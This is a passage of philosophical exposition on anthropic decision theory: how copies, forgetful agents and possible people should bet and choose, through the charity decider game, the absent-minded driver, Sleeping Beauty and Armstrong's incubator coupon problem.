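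Elga is uneasy for a different reason. Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats that had experiences matching his own and would be tortured if they surrendered. On reading the message, he would conclude that he was probably one of these brains and would refuse to surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could respond with thousands of brains that would be tortured if they didn't surrender, and Dr Evil could have prepared millions. It would be odd for the fate of the Earth to depend on who could make more brains.

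### Should he doubt it at all?

Dr Evil would avoid this arms race if he followed Schwarz (2025), who holds in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that he should remain confident that he is Dr Evil. On this view, people shouldn't revise a belief because of information they had rationally considered irrelevant to it. If someone had told Dr Evil last week that a duplicate of him would exist today, he wouldn't have doubted that he was the original. So he has no reason to doubt it when he learns of the duplicate today, even if his evidence no longer favours either identity.

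Schwarz argues, in part, that people could fool themselves if they had to consider themselves equally likely to be any of their copies. A woman who finds a lump in her neck could have a hundred copies of herself made, all with harmless cysts. Under that rule, she could then become confident that her own lump was harmless. It is hard to believe that making the copies would be a rational way to stop worrying about cancer.

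He also describes a pair of bets that lose money for anyone who becomes unsure which copy he is. On Monday, a man who is about to duplicate himself pays $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if he ever went to school. He did, so the ticket is a bargain. By Saturday the duplicate exists, and the man is no longer sure whether he is the original or the duplicate, who never went to school. He now pays $0.40 for a ticket worth $1 if he *never* went to school. He has spent $1.30 and will collect $1, a loss of $0.30 that he could have foreseen on Monday.

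Only the original loses money. Schwarz notes that the bookmaker might offer Saturday's ticket to both men and so could not count on a profit. If both buy it, the duplicate pays $0.40 and collects $1, a gain of $0.60, which leaves the two men together $0.30 better off. Whether the bets show that the man is irrational therefore depends on whose money he cared about on Monday. Similarly, on the payoffs above, a disposition to surrender leaves the man on the moon 10 worse off and the man in the laboratory 100 better off. If Dr Evil's selfishness is physical, he cares only about the man on the moon and would want to get rid of that disposition in advance, but if it is psychological, he cares about both men and would want to keep it.

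## Can copies that share one goal suffer the same reversal?

Dai's egoist changed her mind because she cared more about herself than about her copy. People who all want the same thing can also feel tempted to abandon their best plan when they learn their position. Their temptation comes from how they combine what they believe with what they can do, and combining these differently can make the plan look right again without changing what they want.

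### Ten people and a charity

The simplest example, from an online commenter known as Psy-Kosh, involves no copying. In its usual form, ten people all want a charity to receive as much money as possible. An organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. He randomly picks one of them to be a "decider" if it lands heads, or nine if it lands tails. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but nothing about the others or the coin. Every decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the organiser pays the charity as follows.

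| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| Every decider says yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| Every decider says nay | $700 | $700 |
| The deciders disagree | (impossible) | $0 |

Suppose the ten meet beforehand to agree on an answer. If they all promise to say yea, the charity can expect ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000 = $550. If they all promise to say nay, it gets $700 for certain, so they settle on nay.

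Then one of them, Jane, hears that she is a decider. She had a 90% chance of hearing this if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads, so she now thinks tails is 90% likely. On those odds, yea is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than the $700 from nay. Every other decider can make the same calculation. If they all act on it, the charity will average $550 over many rounds instead of $700.

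All ten rank the outcomes by a single world utility, the size of the donation, so none of them is selfish. Jane has learned an ordinary fact about what the organiser did.

### What Jane leaves out

Jane is right that tails is 90% likely. Her $910 forecast of the donation is also correct, given that she is a decider and every decider says yea. But she goes wrong when she uses this forecast to choose her answer.

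There are 20 equally likely cases. After heads, any of the ten people may be the only decider, and after tails, any of the ten may be the only one left out.

| | Cases out of 20 | Donation if deciders say yea | Donation if deciders say nay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, and Jane is a decider | 9 | $1,000 | $700 |
| Heads, and Jane is the decider | 1 | $100 | $700 |
| Tails, and Jane is left out | 1 | $1,000 | $700 |
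| Heads, and someone else is the decider | 9 | $100 | $700 |

The ten cases in which Jane is a decider average $910 if deciders say yea. The other ten average $190, and all twenty average $550. When Jane learns that she is a decider, she drops the last two rows. But the charity gets $1,000 only if eight other people also say yea, so she is assuming that they will reason as she does. If they do, somebody else will also say yea in each of the nine cases in the last row, which costs the charity $600 each time. Jane therefore counts what the charity gains when they all reason alike but omits most of what it loses.

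She could instead take the others' answers as given and ask what difference her own makes. If she expects the others to keep to the agreement, saying yea produces a disagreement after tails and $100 after heads, so it is worth 0.1 × $100 = $10. Saying nay is worth $700, so she has no reason to break the agreement. However, if she expects the others to say yea, then yea is worth $910 and nay is worth 0.1 × $700 = $70. Either agreement is therefore stable once made, although one is worse. Similarly, copies with a shared goal could get stuck on the worse colour in the case of the red and blue buttons.

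A third approach is to divide the credit. After tails, nine people each treat the whole $1,000 as the result of their own answer. If each claims only a ninth of the payoff, yea is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 to a decider, and nay is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. These are a fifth of the original $550 and $700, so nay is again better. Being picked makes tails nine times as likely as heads, and dividing the credit by nine cancels that out. Jane's original sum used the shifted odds without dividing the credit.

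### Green rooms and red rooms

Psy-Kosh was responding to a puzzle about copies that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, posed in 2009. An experimenter looks up a binary digit of pi that you don't know, rather than tossing a coin. If it is 1, he makes 18 copies of you in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0, he makes 2 in green rooms and 18 in red. The copies all care about each other. He then asks those in green rooms whether to give $1 to every copy in a green room and take $3 from every copy in a red room, and does so only if they all agree.

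If the digit is 1, the copies gain 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 in total. If it is 0, they lose 18 × $3 − 2 × $1 = $52. Beforehand, a policy of agreeing is worth ½ × $12 − ½ × $52 = −$20, so you would want your copies to refuse. But a copy who wakes in a green room thinks there is a 90% chance that the digit is 1. She values agreement at 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60, so she agrees.

Yudkowsky first suspected that the conflict came from adding up benefits to a varying number of friends in green rooms. He then found the same conflict among agents who care only about how many paperclips exist. Suppose that agreeing creates one paperclip if the digit is 1 and destroys three if it is 0. The expected value of agreeing is −1 paperclip beforehand and +0.6 for a copy who wakes in a green room. He took this as an argument that agents would not want their future versions to update on this kind of evidence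 about themselves. Psy-Kosh replied that twenty ordinary people drawing green and red marbles from a bucket would face the same calculation, so the puzzle can't depend on anything specific to copying.

Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the copies should divide responsibility. A copy in a green room would count herself as 1/18 responsible for creating the one paperclip, or half responsible for destroying the three. The expected value of agreeing is then 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1, so she refuses. Yudkowsky disliked the idea, and it does look ad hoc. A more principled form of the same correction appears in work on a forgetful driver.

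### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the motorway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. At each exit he is in much the same position as one of two copies who share a goal and can't tell which copy they are.

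If the driver can't randomise, he must either always exit, which gets him 0, or always continue, which gets him 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He now wants to change his plan, although he knew all along that he would reach an exit.

Randomising helps him, because it gives him some chance of passing the first exit and taking the second. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². The plan is worth

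*V(p)* = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest at *p* = ⅔, where it equals 4/3. The best plan is therefore to continue two times out of three.

Once on the road, the driver is again tempted to change his plan. Under this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so at an exit he assigns probability 3/5 to its being the first. Suppose he now considers continuing with some new probability *r*, at this exit and at any later one. His expected payoff is *V(r)* if he is at the first exit and *r* + 4(1 − *r*) if he is at the second. Weighting these by 3/5 and 2/5 gives 1.6 if he keeps *r* at ⅔, but 1.8 if he lowers it to ⅓. Yet a driver who continued with probability ⅓ at each exit would average *V*(⅓) = 1, which is less than the 4/3 he would average under the original plan.

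He has counted the second exit twice. *V(r)* already includes what he will do there if he is now at the first exit. He then adds the possibility that he is at the second exit now, and assumes that the new *r* applies there too. Since leaving the motorway is the better choice only at the second exit, counting that exit twice makes him too keen to leave.

Piccione and Rubinstein show that the temptation disappears if he decides only about the exit in front of him and assumes that he will follow the plan at the other one. Leaving now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 1 if he is at the second exit and ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2 if he is at the first, because the second is still ahead. Its expected value is therefore also 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he may as well randomise as planned. They prove that in any problem of this kind with a single decision maker, he can't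 gain by departing from a best plan in this way.

The economists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry think this is the only correct way to analyse the problem, because the driver can't control what he does at an exit where he isn't. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that it is one reasonable assumption among several. They argue that if he departs from his plan now, he has some reason to expect he would do the same in identical circumstances later. They also find the version without randomisation more puzzling, and there the test fails, because a driver who plans always to continue can gain by leaving just this once, even if he assumes he will keep to his plan at the other exit.

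### Which beliefs go with which decision theory

The driver's reasoning has two parts that can vary separately, one of which is his belief about where he is. A thirder weights each exit by how often the plan would bring him there, which gives 3/5 for the first exit. A halfer keeps the probability he gave each whole journey in the bar and divides it equally among the exits that journey reaches. A third of journeys end at the first exit and the other two-thirds reach both, so he gives the first exit ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ = ⅔.

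The other part is his decision theory. Only an evidential decision theorist treats his choice at one exit as evidence of what he does at the other. The table shows how a plan to continue with probability 2/3 fares under each combination.

| | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | Indifferent (1.6 either way), so he keeps the plan | Prefers to continue one time in three |
| Halfer | Prefers to continue for certain (5/3, against 4/3 for leaving) | Keeps the plan |

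The evidential halfer keeps the plan because he is certain to reach an exit and so gives every journey its original probability. His sum is *V(p)*, as it was in the bar.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) state the general results in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, building on earlier work by Piccione and Rubinstein and by Oesterheld and Conitzer. A plan that is best ex ante is stable for an evidential halfer, meaning that he never wants to depart from it when he has to act. Any plan that is stable for an evidential halfer is also stable for a causal thirder. These results allow the agent to randomise, and they assume a halfer who updates only by ruling out worlds in which nobody has his present evidence. In Yudkowsky's puzzle, somebody wakes in a green room whatever the digit is, so this halfer stays at 50%, values agreement at −$20 and refuses.

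The causal thirder's success is easiest to explain when the payoffs of separate awakenings add up. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, calls such games additive and proves that a causal thirder always gets the highest expected total in them. Suppose Sleeping Beauty has to press Left or Right every time she wakes. Left pays 3 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 if it landed tails. On Sunday, the best plan is to press Right, which pays twice after tails and has an expected total of ½ × 2 × 2 = 2, compared with ½ × 3 = 1.5 for Left. This calculation weights each awakening by the probability of the coin toss that leads to it, so all three possible awakenings count equally. The thirder also gives them equal probability, so she values Right at ⅔ × 2 = 4/3 and Left at ⅓ × 3 = 1, and presses Right. A causal halfer gives too little weight to each tails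 awakening, values Left at 1.5 and Right at 1, and presses Left.

If the payoff for Left rises to 5, the best plan becomes Left, with an expected total of 2.5 against 2 for Right. An evidential thirder presses Right anyway, because she calculates ⅔ × 2 × 2 = 8/3 for Right and 5/3 for Left. She counts the second awakening twice, because her belief makes tails twice as likely as heads and her decision theory also credits her with both presses. Jane made the same mistake in the case with nine deciders.

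The philosopher R. A. Briggs turned this double counting into a pair of bets that together lose money however the coin lands. In a version with a few cents added to make each bet attractive, Beauty wins $15.20 on Sunday's bet if the coin lands heads and loses $14.90 if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can take a second bet, which loses $19.90 after heads and wins $5.10 after tails. An evidential thirder values the second bet at ⅔ × $10.20 − ⅓ × $19.90, or about 17 cents, so she accepts and loses $4.70 overall either way. An evidential halfer and a causal thirder would both refuse the second bet.

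### Stable plans that aren't the best

A plan can be stable without being the best one, like the agreement to say yea in the charity game. Conitzer gives an example with no coin toss. Beauty wakes three times, with no memory of the other times, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she is a causal decision theorist and assumes that her other two presses match each other, pressing Right this time earns her $100 more than pressing Left, whichever button the other two presses are. She reasons the same way each time and ends up with $100, when pressing Left every time would have earned her $200.

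Mistaken beliefs can't explain Beauty's low payout, since everyone agrees that each day has a probability of ⅓. Conitzer concludes that a low payout is poor evidence of mistaken beliefs, at least if one accepts causal decision theory. If Beauty can randomise, her best plan is to press Right about 15% of the time, which is worth about $221. A causal decision theorist who expected to follow that plan on the other days would have no reason to depart from it today. But the same holds if she expected to press Right every time, so the theory permits the best plan without ensuring that she follows it.

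### Copies that are similar but not identical

The result for evidential halfers also assumes that a choice is evidence only about choices made with exactly the same information. This assumption fails if Jane thinks the other deciders reason as she does. She knows she is Jane, and "Jane is a decider" was only 50% likely beforehand, so even a halfer should raise her probability for tails to 90%. The other deciders have different names and therefore different information, but their situations mirror hers. If she treats her answer as evidence about theirs, she again calculates an expected value of $910 for yea and says yea.

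Conitzer gives a smaller example of this failure. He goes further in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (2015), with a set of bets that lose money for evidential decision theorists, whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument assumes that their choices are evidence about what they would do with different but symmetric information. An evidential decision theorist could deny this, but not easily when the two situations differ only in a label.

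Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, try to extend the causal thirder's success beyond exact copies. They begin with Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both it and a second box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if he predicted that you would take it alone. Causal decision theorists ordinarily take both boxes. But if you think there is an even chance that you are a simulation run to make the prediction, your choice may cause the predictor to fill the box. Taking only the closed box is then better by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

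When the other parties' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's own policy, their most general method finds beliefs that make the ex ante best policy acceptable to a causal decision theorist. The method doesn't work if that behaviour can jump. They argue that in some such cases, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief would always make the best policy acceptable.

Some people reject the demand that these results try to meet. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an essay on evidential decision theory (EDT), defends the evidential thirder who takes both of Briggs's bets. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the second bet. If she can't, she wakes up believing that tails is likely and that her choice is correlated with any other she makes, and the essay finds no reason for her to decide as if it were still Sunday. The essay also objects to choosing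 beliefs to suit a decision theory, since the probability of tails shouldn't depend on how one thinks people ought to act. This is a fair objection to using bets to settle what Beauty should believe, but it offers little to the ten people in the charity game, who still prefer that the charity get $700 rather than an average of $550.

### Why the egoist gets no help

In all the results about stable plans, each outcome has a single payoff for the decision maker, whichever position she occupies when she acts. The driver wants to get home just as much at the first exit as at the second. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* makes this assumption explicit for evidential halfers, who have to care about the payoffs of agents in the same situation as much as about their own, so the payoff has to be a world utility.

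Dai's egoist doesn't have a payoff of this kind. After the knock, she is certain that she is the chooser, so thirders and halfers agree about her probabilities, and no other choice is linked to hers. She should therefore keep the 1 unit under all four combinations in the driver's table. Her preference doesn't come from double counting, and correcting the odds or dividing the credit wouldn't change it. In the charity game, by contrast, Jane can return to the agreed plan just by changing her calculation.

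One case in Cooper and colleagues' paper involves a world utility even though it concerns two self-interested twins. Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora takes a drug that makes her face the decision twice without remembering the first time. In one version, Dorothea can model her twin as running three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion, so she thinks the probability that she is the real Dorothea is only 1/7. Even so, she judges every option by how long the real Dorothea will spend in prison. This is a world utility because it concerns what happens to a named individual. A simulation who cared about what happened to *herself* would have no obvious reason to care about Dorothea's sentence.

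Another option is to treat selfish copies as separate players with separate payoffs. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend Piccione and Rubinstein's test to games with several players and prove that every finite game has at least one set of strategies that passes it. But passing only means that no player wants to depart from her strategy when she acts. If the chooser in Dai's example is a player with her own payoff, Keep passes and Give fails, even though both women would have voted for Give before the knock.

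Conitzer also describes a Beauty with purely indexical preferences. She gets her reward in chocolate as soon as she presses a button, and she cares only about the next few minutes. If she knew that she would wake on both days but get chocolate only on Tuesday, she would hope that today was Tuesday. In the game that gives a reward of 3 for Left after heads and 2 for Right after tails, a halfer with these preferences presses Left and a thirder presses Right. The thirder can't defend her choice by saying that Right produces more chocolate over the whole experiment, because neither of them cares about the total.

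## What should a selfish copy pay for a bet before it knows which copy it is?

Conitzer's chocolate-loving Beauty has to decide how likely tails is before she can choose a button. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory avoids that step. ("Anthropic" here refers to reasoning from one's own existence as an observer.) An agent who follows the theory uses only the coin's ordinary odds, what she cares about in each world, and the links between her decision and other people's. The theory gives clear answers for people who care about all the copies. For selfish people, Armstrong and his critics kept arriving at two different answers, and they took about three years to work out why.

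### The incubator bet

The test case is Bostrom's incubator, a machine that tosses a coin and creates one person if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. Nobody it creates can tell whether there is another person. Each can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and the problem is to find the most they should pay for it. Their decisions are linked, so after tails either both buy or both refuse.

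Call the price £*x*. A buyer loses *x* after heads and gains 1 − *x* after tails. Someone who cares about everybody's total welfare counts the gain twice, because two people make it, so buying is worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2.

This is positive as long as *x* is below ⅔, so she pays up to about 67p. Someone who serves an impersonal cause pays the same. Someone who cares about average welfare counts the gain only once, so buying is worth

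½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*,

and she stops at 50p.

The two therefore disagree at a price of 60p. Over 1,000 runs, about 500 people lose 60p each after heads and about 1,000 people gain 40p each after tails, so together they gain about £100. The person who cares about the average refuses, because everyone loses 60p in half the worlds and gains only 40p in the other half.

Both sums are calculated from the standpoint of someone planning before the toss, but the incubator has no such person. Armstrong addresses this with two principles. Under *anthropic diachronic consistency*, copies decide as an earlier agent with the same preferences would have committed them to decide. This covers the ordinary Sleeping Beauty, who can make plans on Sunday. Under *irrelevant outside details*, two problems call for the same decision if they offer the same consequences with the same probabilities,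 whatever else differs between them. The people in the incubator should therefore act as if they were copies of an original Beauty. To make this plausible, Armstrong imagines that a potion has made Beauty forget everything before Monday, and that someone offers to sell her those memories while she thinks about the coupon, though it is hard to see how any of them would be worth buying.

The 50p price also assumes that nobody else is around. If Beauty's average includes outsiders who can't buy coupons, her price rises to 57p with one outsider, 65p with ten, and almost 67p with very many, because the coin then barely changes the size of the population. Armstrong compares this to a well-known difficulty for halfers, whose probabilities change with the choice of reference class.

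### What selfishness leaves open

A selfish person counts only her own winnings. If she thinks tails has probability *q*, her expected gain from buying the coupon at price *x* is *q*(1 − *x*) − (1 − *q*)*x* = *q* − *x*, so she pays up to *q*. A halfer pays up to 50p and a thirder up to 67p, because they disagree about the probability of tails. Adding an original Beauty who plans on Sunday doesn't settle the price either, because an egoist in her position, like Dai's before the copying, could either average her copies' winnings or add them up.

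To find what is missing, Armstrong names the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, though they are otherwise identical. Only one of them exists after heads, with an equal chance of being either, and both exist after tails. The table shows what buying the coupon is worth to Sleeping Beauty in each world. Refusing is always worth 0.

| World | Probability | Total concern | Average concern | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
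|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The two selfish columns differ only in the second row, where Sleeping Beauty doesn't exist and somebody exactly like her is out of pocket. Ordinary selfishness doesn't determine whether she should mind, because ordinary people never have to put a value on such a world. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty, so buying is worth

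¼ × (−*x*) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − ¾*x*,

and she pays up to 67p. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whoever has her mind in the heads world, so buying is worth ½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*, and she stops at 50p. After tails, neither kind of Beauty cares about the other copy.

Beauty could also count Snow White's loss in the second row at a fraction *λ* of her own. Her highest price would then be 2/(3 + *λ*), which is ⅔ when *λ* is 0 and ½ when *λ* is 1. With *λ* = ½, she would pay up to 57p.

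Anthropic diachronic consistency doesn't apply to selfish copies, because they don't share the same preferences. Armstrong therefore adds a third principle, *irrelevant inside details*. If two situations have the same set-up, the same possible linked decisions and the same utility for each agent under each of those decisions, the agents should make the same decisions in both. The columns for average concern and psychological selfishness are identical, so those two agents pay the same price. Physical selfishness gives half the expected utility of total concern, but halving all of an agent's utilities doesn't change her choice, so these two agents also pay the same price. The halving does matter if an agent has mixed motives. An agent with an equal mixture of average and total concern pays 60p, while one with an equal mixture of average concern and physical selfishness pays 57p.

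A causal decision theorist could reject this third principle because it treats the link between the copies' decisions as part of the problem. Armstrong answers that selfish agents can think of the principle as a deal that each of them would like everyone to accept.

These prices needn't reflect what anyone believes about the coin. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, describes copies of unequal mass who bet as if they were more likely to be the heavier ones, but only because they value a heavier copy's winnings more. Armstrong goes further in *Anthropic probabilities and cost functions*, arguing that there are no probabilities of this kind until we add some details about preferences. When someone says "I would expect to see tails", it isn't clear whether "I" means her, all her copies or some weighted average of them. Armstrong's claim seems too strong, since a person with no money at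 stake can still wonder how the coin landed.

### Armstrong's first answer

At first, Armstrong did not distinguish the two kinds of selfishness. In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), he argued that all selfish copies should pay at most 50p, like people who care about the average. A selfish copy that buys at price *x* loses *x* after heads and gains 1 − *x* after tails, and the average changes by the same amounts. He proposed an axiom, an early form of irrelevant inside details, that requires such similar problems to have the same solution.

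In the comments on Armstrong's post, a reader called Manfred proposed a counterexample to the axiom that puts the two people in the tails world into two different worlds. Suppose the machine tosses a second coin. It creates one person after heads–heads, nobody after heads–tails, and one person after either result that begins with tails. Someone who cares about the average now values buying at ¼ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*), so she pays up to 67p. Armstrong responded by restricting the axiom to problems with the same number of people in each world. The restriction avoids the counterexample, but it is awkward for a selfish person, who has no obvious reason to care whether the other person is in the next room or in another possible world.

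Wei Dai's objection in the same discussion is harder to answer. Suppose an experimenter brings 100 people in off the street and tosses a coin. He tells 99 of them how it landed and the other one the opposite. Most people who heard "heads" would pay up to 99p for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed heads.

Now suppose that being selfish means averaging over everyone you might be, which is everyone who heard "heads". After heads there are 99 such people, and each gains 1 − *x*. After tails the only such person loses *x*. Averaging within each world gives ½ × (1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*), so you would pay at most 50p, the same as if you had heard nothing.

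Armstrong replied that someone who averages over all 100 people does pay up to 99p. Dai pointed out that the argument about the incubator requires averaging only over the people you could be. Anyone who averaged that way would ignore any piece of evidence that somebody receives in every possible world, so if the universe is infinite and everything happens somewhere, they would never learn anything.

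Physical selfishness avoids this problem. A woman who cares only about herself existed before the toss, and she had a 99% chance of hearing the truth. Her expected gain from buying is ½ × 0.99 × (1 − *x*) − ½ × 0.01 × *x*, which is positive for any price below 99p. Dai's example is therefore a strong objection to treating every selfish choice as an average over people with the same evidence. It is less clear what follows for the incubator, where nobody existed before the toss.

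### A gnome in each cell

Beluga (2014), in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, tried to settle the question by adding someone who existed before the toss. When people share a goal, it is enough to imagine a benevolent creator who programs them with the price that best serves it. That price is 67p if the goal is the total and 50p if it is the average, as before. But such a creator can't side with both of two selfish people who want different things.

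Beluga therefore puts a gnome in each of the two cells before the machine tosses the coin. A gnome doesn't know which cell the machine will use if the coin lands heads. If a human appears in his cell, he adopts that human's goal and advises her on the coupon. There are four equally likely cases, since he may be in either cell and the coin may land either way. His cell is empty in one of them. Two of the other three are tails cases, so a gnome who sees a human concludes that tails is ⅔ likely and tells a selfish human to pay up to 67p.

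The gnome was there all along and might have seen an empty cell, so seeing a human is ordinary evidence for tails. Beluga saw no reason for a selfish human to ignore the gnome's advice.

*Stunned by Sleeping Beauty* (Walleghem, 2024) uses a similar outsider, Prince Probability, to argue about Beauty's beliefs. Beauty is in one of two sealed labs, and if the coin landed tails, a copy of her is in the other. The Prince opens one lab at random. He has a ¾ chance of finding a Beauty and a ¼ chance of finding one whose coin landed heads, so if he finds one, he should give heads a probability of ⅓. Beauty learns nothing about the coin from his visit, because he was equally likely to open her door whether it landed heads or tails. Walleghem argues that she should agree with him when they meet, so she must already have given heads a probability of ⅓.

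A halfer can answer that the Prince might have found the lab empty, while Beauty could never have found herself missing. Walleghem suggests that Beauty call her own lab "Lab 2" and treat the presence of a Beauty in Lab 2 as something she has learned. A Beauty was certain to be there after tails but only 50% likely after heads. But Beauty chose the label because she was there, and she would have called the other lab "Lab 2" if she had woken in it. Still, the halfer's position is awkward, because a halfer Beauty and the Prince can tell each other everything they know and go on disagreeing about the coin.

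### When a person should follow the gnome's advice

The gnome gives bad advice to people who care about each other, as Beluga recognised. Suppose the humans care about their total winnings. A gnome who sees a human counts two coupons after tails and values buying at ⅓ × (−*x*) + ⅔ × 2(1 − *x*). This is positive up to 80p, so he recommends buying at 75p. But calculated before the toss, buying at 75p loses an average of 12.5p (1 − 1.5 × 0.75 = −0.125). The gnome makes the same mistake as Jane in the charity game. He ignores the case in which his own cell is empty, even though the person in the other cell would also buy and lose her money.

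A commenter called lackofcheese found a preference that would make 80p correct. A person may care about the total in every possible world, or only in worlds where she exists. If her concern is conditional on her existence, she gives every world without her the same value, say 0. The next table compares the two kinds of concern, with "her cell" meaning the cell that she or her gnome occupies.

| What she cares about | Heads, her cell is empty (1/4) | Heads, she exists (1/4) | Tails (1/2) | Highest price |
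|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | −*x* | −*x* | 2 − 2*x* | 2/3 |
| Total, but only if she exists | 0 | −*x* | 2 − 2*x* | 4/5 |
| Average | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 1/2 |
| Average, but only if she exists | 0 | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 2/3 |
| Her own money | 0 | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 2/3 |

At 75p, the person in the second row gains 1 − 1.25 × 0.75 = 0.0625, or about 6p. She isn't making Jane's mistake, because she doesn't care what happens to the other person if she herself was never created. The last two rows are identical, so physical selfishness leads to the same choices as caring about the average only if one exists.

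Armstrong at first denied that conditional and unconditional total concern were different goals, since they agree in every world where the person exists. He also argued for 50p another way, by treating selfishness as an equal mixture of total concern and hatred of the other copy. After tails, the other copy's gain cancels the hater's own, and after heads she loses *x*, so she never buys. Someone with total concern pays up to 67p, and mixing the two goals equally gives a maximum price of exactly 50p. But this counts the loss after heads as the hater's own whichever of the two people exists, as a psychologically selfish person would. If the hater doesn't care about a world where only the other person exists, the mixture gives a maximum of 57p. If she hates the other person in that world too, the other's loss of *x* pleases her. This cancels her own possible loss and makes her indifferent to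 every price, so the mixture gives a maximum of 67p.

Armstrong tested the gnome argument by changing how the gnomes feel about an empty cell:

- If a gnome with an empty cell adopts the goal of the nearest human instead, he expects ¼ × (−*x*) + ¼ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*), and his limit is 50p.
- If a gnome with an empty cell *hates* the human in the other one, her loss pleases him. His two heads cases cancel out, and he is willing to go up to £1.

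Each of these gnomes wants exactly what the human in his cell wants, if she exists. They disagree about the price because they want different things if she doesn't. In the formula 2/(3 + *λ*), *λ* is 0 for Beluga's gnome, 1 for the gnome who turns to the nearest human, and −1 for the gnome who hates the nearest human.

Beluga therefore added the condition that the gnome must share the selfish person's goal whenever she exists and be indifferent between outcomes whenever she doesn't. If he meets it, she should take the advice he would have committed himself to before the toss. lackofcheese stated the condition more generally, requiring that the two value every possible world alike and that the human know nothing the gnome doesn't. The gnome must also exist whichever way the coin lands. If the machine creates gnomes only alongside humans, the gnomes are in the same position as the humans and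 their advice adds nothing.

The gnome argument is sound for a person who meets these conditions, but it can't show that she should meet them. A psychologically selfish person cares what happens when her own cell is empty and someone just like her is in the other cell, so she should consult the gnome who turns to the nearest human.

An adviser's odds also depend on how he came to meet the person he advises. *Anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* illustrates this with a sailor who tosses a coin and has one child after heads, in either Amsterdam or Boston, or one in each city after tails. If you search only Amsterdam and find a child, you should give tails a probability of ⅔, because a child was certain to be there after tails but only 50% likely to be there after heads. But if someone else searches both cities and brings you a child from Amsterdam, you should stay at 50%,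 since you were going to meet a child either way.

The child can agree with you in both cases. She starts with a ⅔ probability that she has a sibling, because she exists. If she then hears that the searcher picked her to meet you, she reasons that this was certain if she is an only child and 50% likely if she has a sibling, which lowers her estimate to ½. Beluga's gnome is like the person who searches one city. An adviser who is sure to have somebody to advise is like the person who waits for the searcher, and learns nothing about the coin from the meeting.

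### The selfish person's reply

Beluga then argued the other side, from the standpoint of a selfish person in cell B. This person objects that she cares about the money in cell B only because she happens to be there. If the coin had landed the other way, somebody else might have been in cell B, but that person would be no more *her* than the person now in cell C is.

She contrasts this with someone who has two possible futures. Both future people have the same past self, who therefore has a reason to care about both. The possible people in the incubator have no common past. She can't gain at the expense of the person in cell C, since they will both make the same choice, and she doesn't care whether that person exists. She decides she may as well act like someone who cares about the average, and refuses to pay more than 50p.

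lackofcheese replied that she still has to decide how much to care about each of the people she could turn out to be. If she knows she is in cell B, she is the person in cell B whether the coin landed heads or tails, which leads to 67p. If she doesn't know her cell, there are two people she could be after tails, and she can either add up their winnings or average them. Averaging gives 50p, but lackofcheese thought it strange that her price would then go up when she learned only which cell she was in.

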